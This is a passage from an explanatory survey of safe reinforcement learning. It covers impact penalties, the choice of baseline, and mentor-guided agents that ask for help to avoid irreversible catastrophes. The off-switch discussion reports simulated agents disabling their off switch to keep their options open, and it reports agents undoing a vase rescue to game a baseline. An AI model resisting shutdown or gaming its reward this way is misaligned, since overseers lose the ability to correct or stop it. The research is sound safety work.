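Krakovna and colleagues show that the choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop people from changing anything. In a simulated restaurant, it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to undo its good work. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.

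They therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks a few steps after the agent puts it on the belt, they also compare how the world would develop after each if the agent then did nothing more. In a third environment, a box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it to the side or into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ_r = 0.99.

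| Baseline | sushi | vase on the belt | box |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting state | takes the dish away | leaves the vase safe | pushes it aside |
| agent never acted | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | pushes it aside |
| agent skipped its last action | leaves the dish | leaves the vase safe | pushes it aside |

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of it, so both moves receive the maximum penalty.

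However, doing nothing is not always a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The method also requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids.

A more basic objection is that not all lost states matter. Relative reachability gives the same weight to every state, so it penalizes adding cream to coffee even if everyone wants cream. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

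### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by their effect on what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to the agent's task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

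R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

A lost state now matters only if it affects what the agent could earn under some auxiliary reward. Whether this answers the objection depends on which rewards the designer chooses. Suppose an agent can break any of ten vases but cannot repair them, and a state records which vases are intact. There are 1,024 states, and each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The table shows the penalty for breaking the first and last vase, without discounting. For attainable utility, the penalty is the average change in the best reward per step.

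| Measure | first vase | tenth vase |
|---|---|---|
| relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| attainable utility, random reward for each state | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| attainable utility, one reward for each intact vase | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under relative reachability, breaking the first vase accounts for about half the total penalty, and breaking the last adds almost nothing. With random rewards, the first vase matters least and the last matters most, because the best of 1,024 random numbers is barely higher than the best of 512. Only rewards chosen specifically for vases treat them all equally. Turner and colleagues suggest first training an agent on tasks such as handling vases and cleaning, then using those tasks as auxiliary goals when the agent takes on a more ambitious task.

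In their experiments, though, random rewards worked well, and as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. This is plausible for small grids, where getting a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals at once, but the vase example shows that it can fail when the agent has many similar options.

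Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable their off switch, undo their own rescue of a vase, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation had the best possible outcome in all five tests. Relative reachability did so in three, but failed the off-switch and vase tests. However, the version tested used the "agent never acted" baseline and penalized only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five with their baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses. The tests therefore support these two design choices more than they support measuring attainable rewards instead of reachable states.

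An agent that is about to be switched off can preserve its options by disabling the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but a penalty that also covers gains can. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also gives the agent less reason to make changes that people want.

Even this penalty can be too small if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose the agent has two chances to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first chance is worth 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second chance. The difference is only 1, even though the agent's choice determines whether it is switched off. As with the rover's shield, the calculation uses what the agent could do next instead of what it will do. Turner and colleagues avoid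 this by comparing the situations after several more steps of doing nothing. A version of their agent that learned without a model of the environment could not make this comparison, and it disabled the switch.

The designer also has to choose λ. In tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode and all auxiliary rewards, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit, like one on long-run average cost, does not protect against a single irreversible disaster.

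## Asking a mentor instead of trying

Most of the methods so far rely on the designer or on recorded failures to identify danger. An agent can also learn about danger while it works, from a mentor who already knows what is fatal. Suppose the rover reaches the rim of a crater that it might not be able to leave. It can ask its operator to take the next action or demonstrate it. If the operator drives around the crater, the rover learns a safe action without trying a dangerous one. This works even if the crater has no exit and nobody can reset the rover.

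An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it never becomes independent. Theorists therefore look for agents whose regret and number of requests both grow more slowly than time, so that they lose less per step and ask less often as time goes on.

### A short list of possible worlds

Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent sees which action the mentor took. The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives the transition probabilities of a finite decision process and the probability of each action the mentor might take in each state. Under every hypothesis, the mentor has to meet two conditions in all states:

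- The mentor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above ε.

By the first condition, any action the mentor might take is safe. The agent uses this in four steps:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
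2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the present state under every hypothesis that is still on the list. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs from the new state and, after delegating, from the mentor's action.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

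The agent needs to delegate only once in the two look-alike worlds, where either action a or action b is fatal. Suppose the agent draws the first world, in which a is the best action. The mentor would never take a in the second world, because it is fatal there, so the agent delegates. The mentor's choice shows the agent which world it is in, and the agent acts alone from then on.

In general, the agent delegates only when hypotheses with a total probability of at least η disagree with the rest about what the mentor might do. Each answer therefore provides, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The threshold also lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single very unlikely hypothesis could make the agent delegate indefinitely. With the threshold, however,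 the agent may drop the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1).

With discount factor γ, the agent effectively plans H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that, for suitable T and η, the regret is at most of order H^(3/4). The number of delegations is of order H^(1/4), except with a probability that shrinks as H grows. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound grows by a factor of 1,000, so the bound per step falls by a factor of ten. The number of delegations grows by a factor of ten.

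This regret is relative to the best policy, so the agent can become much better than its mentor. Kosoy points out that if no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have linear regret, while Kosoy's agent would learn to act well.

The main limitation is the list of hypotheses. The regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon has to be more than a million times longer to get the same loss per step. The designer also has to choose T and η in advance for a particular discount factor.

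### Mentee asks when it expects to learn

Mentee, the agent of Cohen and colleagues that leaves exploration to a mentor, does not need a short list. It can consider every computable environment, including ones where no situation ever recurs. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. At each step it does the following:

1. For every m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor acts for m steps. It measures this by how far its beliefs would move (the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old).
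2. It combines these amounts into a probability β.
3. With probability β, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs.
4. It updates its beliefs about the environment, and also its beliefs about the mentor if the mentor acted.

The probability of asking is

β = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, (η/m) · V(m, k))

where V(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's actions. Here k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant that sets how readily Mentee asks. The older values keep β up long enough for the mentor to have a chance of completing a plan that takes m steps.

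Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β tends to 0 and so does any shortfall of Mentee's value below the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's horizon stays bounded and that Mentee assigns nonzero prior probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor's policy does not have to be good. As with Inq, the asymptotically optimal agent that also explores to gain information, β tends to 0 because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. The theorem gives no rate for either limit.

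It also doesn't guarantee that Mentee survives, because the comparison starts from wherever Mentee has ended up. Cohen and colleagues note that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on a wrong belief. This can happen at the first step, when no older values exist. Only the terms with k = 0 count then, and their weights add up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645. Mentee therefore acts alone with probability at least 0.355, however much it could learn by asking, whereas Kosoy's agent would have delegated. On average over the two look-alike worlds, half of these first actions are fatal, so the probability that Mentee is lost at the first step is at least about 18 percent.

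Mentee also keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment. If the mentor never takes a certain path, Mentee learns that the mentor avoids it, but not that the path is dangerous.

In the grid experiment where Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents, its mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee also got more reward than this mentor, and deferred to it on only about 7 percent of steps. The traps' severity probably helped, because Mentee's prior gave an unknown cell a one in four chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 per step forever, while a dispenser gave at most 1. Mentee therefore had good reason to stay on cells the mentor had already crossed. The test would be harder with milder or rarer traps.

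### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers only survival. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks. The payoff μ(x, a) of action a in situation x is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the agent's probability of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

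This objective requires the total regret to tend to 0 as T grows, not just the regret per step. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1 percent risk at each step survives 10,000 steps with a probability of about 0.005 percent. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's actions. It never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

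To learn anything about situations in which it has not asked, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, there is a constant L such that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all situations x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. In situation x, the agent can do what the mentor would do there or copy what the mentor did in x′. The more similar the two situations are, the less it can lose by copying. Suppose L is 0.001 per degree of slope and the mentor drove straight up a slope of 10 degrees. If the rover does the same on a slope of 12 degrees, its chance of survival is at most 0.002 lower than with the mentor's own choice. SafeMDP relied on a similar condition, but its designer had to know L, and here nobody has to.

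Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization, the worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of requests is sublinear. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

In the proof, x is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The proof divides the range of x into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the agent learns nothing about the next section from the mentor's answer in this one.

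With a million steps, L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the average risk of a wrong action is only 0.000025. If the agent asks in 1,000 of the sections, it has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them, which means about 450,000 wrong actions. Its probability of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

### When a few answers are enough

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension of the class of policies the mentor might have. For two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. Suppose the rover knows that its mentor climbs slopes below some limit and drives around steeper ones, but doesn't know the limit. For a single slope, both actions are possible. For two slopes, no limit lets the mentor climb the steeper one and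 avoid the gentler one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction with the sections, every combination is possible, so the dimension grows without bound as the number of sections increases.

The situations also have to be somewhat random. Plaut and colleagues require them to be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Otherwise, an adversary could always choose the next slope between the steepest one the mentor is known to climb and the gentlest one the mentor is known to avoid, and the rover would have to guess every time. The theorem also covers situations chosen by an adversary if the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the class of slope limits does not meet.

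The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At each step, it then works as follows:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights (or, if it has just asked, one that agrees with the mentor) and looks up that policy's action.
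3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks the mentor.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the loss from each difference. With n numbers per situation, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), which tends to 0, and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is sublinear.

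### From survival to reward

An agent could satisfy this objective without ever doing anything useful, provided that is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell asked whether a similar guarantee is possible for reward in a decision process with irreversible actions, and later proved with Liévano-Karim that it is. Their result allows infinitely many states and multichain processes, and does not rely on resets. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and then follow their own trajectories. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, regret therefore grows at every step.

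The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one.

An algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's action from feedback after every step can be adapted to learn from occasional feedback. The adapted algorithm asks the mentor at random on about k of the T steps and learns only from those. If the original makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the adapted one makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes in T steps, on average. R(k) grows only logarithmically because the policy class contains the mentor's policy.

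With the distance check, the agent also asks the mentor whenever it has no earlier answer within a distance ε that supports its action. By local generalization, each remaining mistake then lowers the chance of survival by at most Lε. The check adds on the order of 1/εⁿ requests, because the agent may need an answer in every region of size ε.

**From survival to reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and bounds its regret in a decision process by T + 1 times its total loss in the survival problem. The proof splits the regret into the reward the agent loses by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the reward it loses by reaching worse states. A mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε, but that state could be Hell, where the agent can lose up to 1 in reward at every remaining step, which is why the bound includes a factor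 of T.

The last reduction requires local generalization to hold for the transition probabilities as well. The payoffs in the survival problem then stand for the probabilities of reaching particular sets of states. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them, and the survival bound holds for all such sets at once.

To see how the reductions fit together, suppose n = 1 and T = 10,000, and set L and all constant and logarithmic factors to 1. The theorem uses k = T^(3/4) = 1,000 and ε = T^(−1/2) = 0.01. The agent then makes about T/k = 10 mistakes. Each mistake changes the next state's probabilities by at most 0.01, so the total change is at most 0.1. Multiplying by T gives a regret of at most 1,000, or 0.1 per step. The agent asks the mentor roughly 1,000 times at random and 100 times because a situation is unfamiliar.

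In general, regret and the number of requests both grow at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with an extra logarithmic factor for regret. The exponent is below 1 for every n, but for large n it is so close to 1 that the guarantee has little practical value. The table shows how many steps the agent must run before the bound limits requests to 10 percent of steps, again with constant factors set to 1.

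| Numbers describing a state (n) | exponent | steps | time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 5/6 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 5 | 11/12 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |
| 10 | 21/22 | 10²² | 300 trillion years |

Describing a camera image takes thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with requests. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state processes in which every error is recoverable. This suggests the slow rate comes mainly from the infinite state space rather than from the irreversible actions.

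### What each guarantee requires

| Work | environment | what the agent knows in advance | mentor | guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | finite decision process | a short list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor | never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | approaches the best policy |
| Cohen and colleagues | any computable environment | a prior that includes the environment and the mentor's policy | any policy, but exploration is only as safe as the mentor | at least matches the mentor from wherever the agent is |
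| Plaut and colleagues, survival | situations that are random or chosen by an adversary | a learnable class of policies, exact distances | satisfies local generalization | survives almost as often as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward | infinite multichain process | the same | the same | earns almost as much as the mentor from the start |

All four need a mentor who can respond in any state the agent gets into, before the agent has to act. A rover on Mars can ask a mentor on Earth only where waiting is safe, because radio signals take minutes to travel between the planets. None of the four requires the agent to be able to return to earlier states or recover lost reward.

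### Mentors who make mistakes

An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's risks. If the mentor has a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe per step, both have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and the agent's regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

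Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to errors because it treats every action the mentor takes as safe. Suppose the mentor carelessly drives on across the plain and comes to no harm, although each such step has a 10 percent chance of ending in the crater. The agent then drops every hypothesis under which the mentor would never do this, including the true one. If the remaining hypotheses all allow driving on, the agent may do it again and again, so a mistake that happens to do no harm can mislead it more than one with visible consequences.

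A mentor may also be unable to recognize a danger, which matters more if the mentor only blocks the agent's unsafe actions than if the mentor acts in its place. Cohen and colleagues argue that blocking is better if the mentor can recognize risky actions as they arise, since it interferes less with the agent. But in a complex environment, there may be dangerous sequences of actions so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never take them, but would not recognize the danger if the agent proposed them. Letting the mentor act protects the agent from these sequences while it explores, but not while it acts on its own beliefs.

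A poor mentor can be useful when failure is not permanent. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated frozen lake on which a third of the cells are holes. The expert plans a short route but ignores the slippery ice, and it never reaches the goal. A learner that follows the expert's route but may deviate from it reached the goal in 98.5 percent of episodes, compared with 28 percent for the best of three other methods. But a fall only ends the episode, so the learner could discover the expert's mistakes by falling. Without resets, the first fall would have ended its learning.

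### Situations that only look familiar

The algorithms of Plaut, Zhu, Russell and Liévano-Karim query the mentor when a situation is far from earlier ones, so they need an exact measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist. If a crucial difference hardly affects the measured distance, the agent will copy the wrong action without querying the mentor.

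In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on those levels.

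Asking helped, even when the agent did it rarely. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain which action to take, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked better, but no better than asking at random, which clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

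Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when to ask, hoping to find out what the agent was missing. The program given the game's images asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program given only the agent's internal representation of the game asked more often without the coin (13.4 percent) than with it (6.1 percent). They conclude that the agent's representation did not include the coin, probably because the agent had never needed to notice it. Distances computed from such a representation would be almost the same with and without the coin, so adjusting the threshold for asking would help little.

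Later experiments found similar problems in a wider range of tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents had no contact with the expert during training. No method was best in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods. In 10 of the 19 environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar observations.

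Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the expert and the test tasks. Using these policies as candidates substantially improved results in 10 environments, so better decisions about when to ask are possible. But all the experts were programs, each request carried a fixed penalty, and the score was average reward, so the results don't show how often an agent would ask in time to prevent an irreversible mistake.

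Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this judgment in language-model agents with programming and database tasks. Each task lacks three to five pieces of information, and the agent discovers the gaps only as it works. The score rewards asking about each gap and penalizes unnecessary questions, so an agent cannot do well by asking about everything. After reinforcement learning with a reward based on this score, agents found more of the gaps, asked fewer unnecessary questions and completed more tasks. Such training needs many examples of questions the agent should have asked, which are easy to collect when a missed question only spoils a programming task. For irreversible mistakes, the examples would have to come from simulations or from accidents that have already happened.
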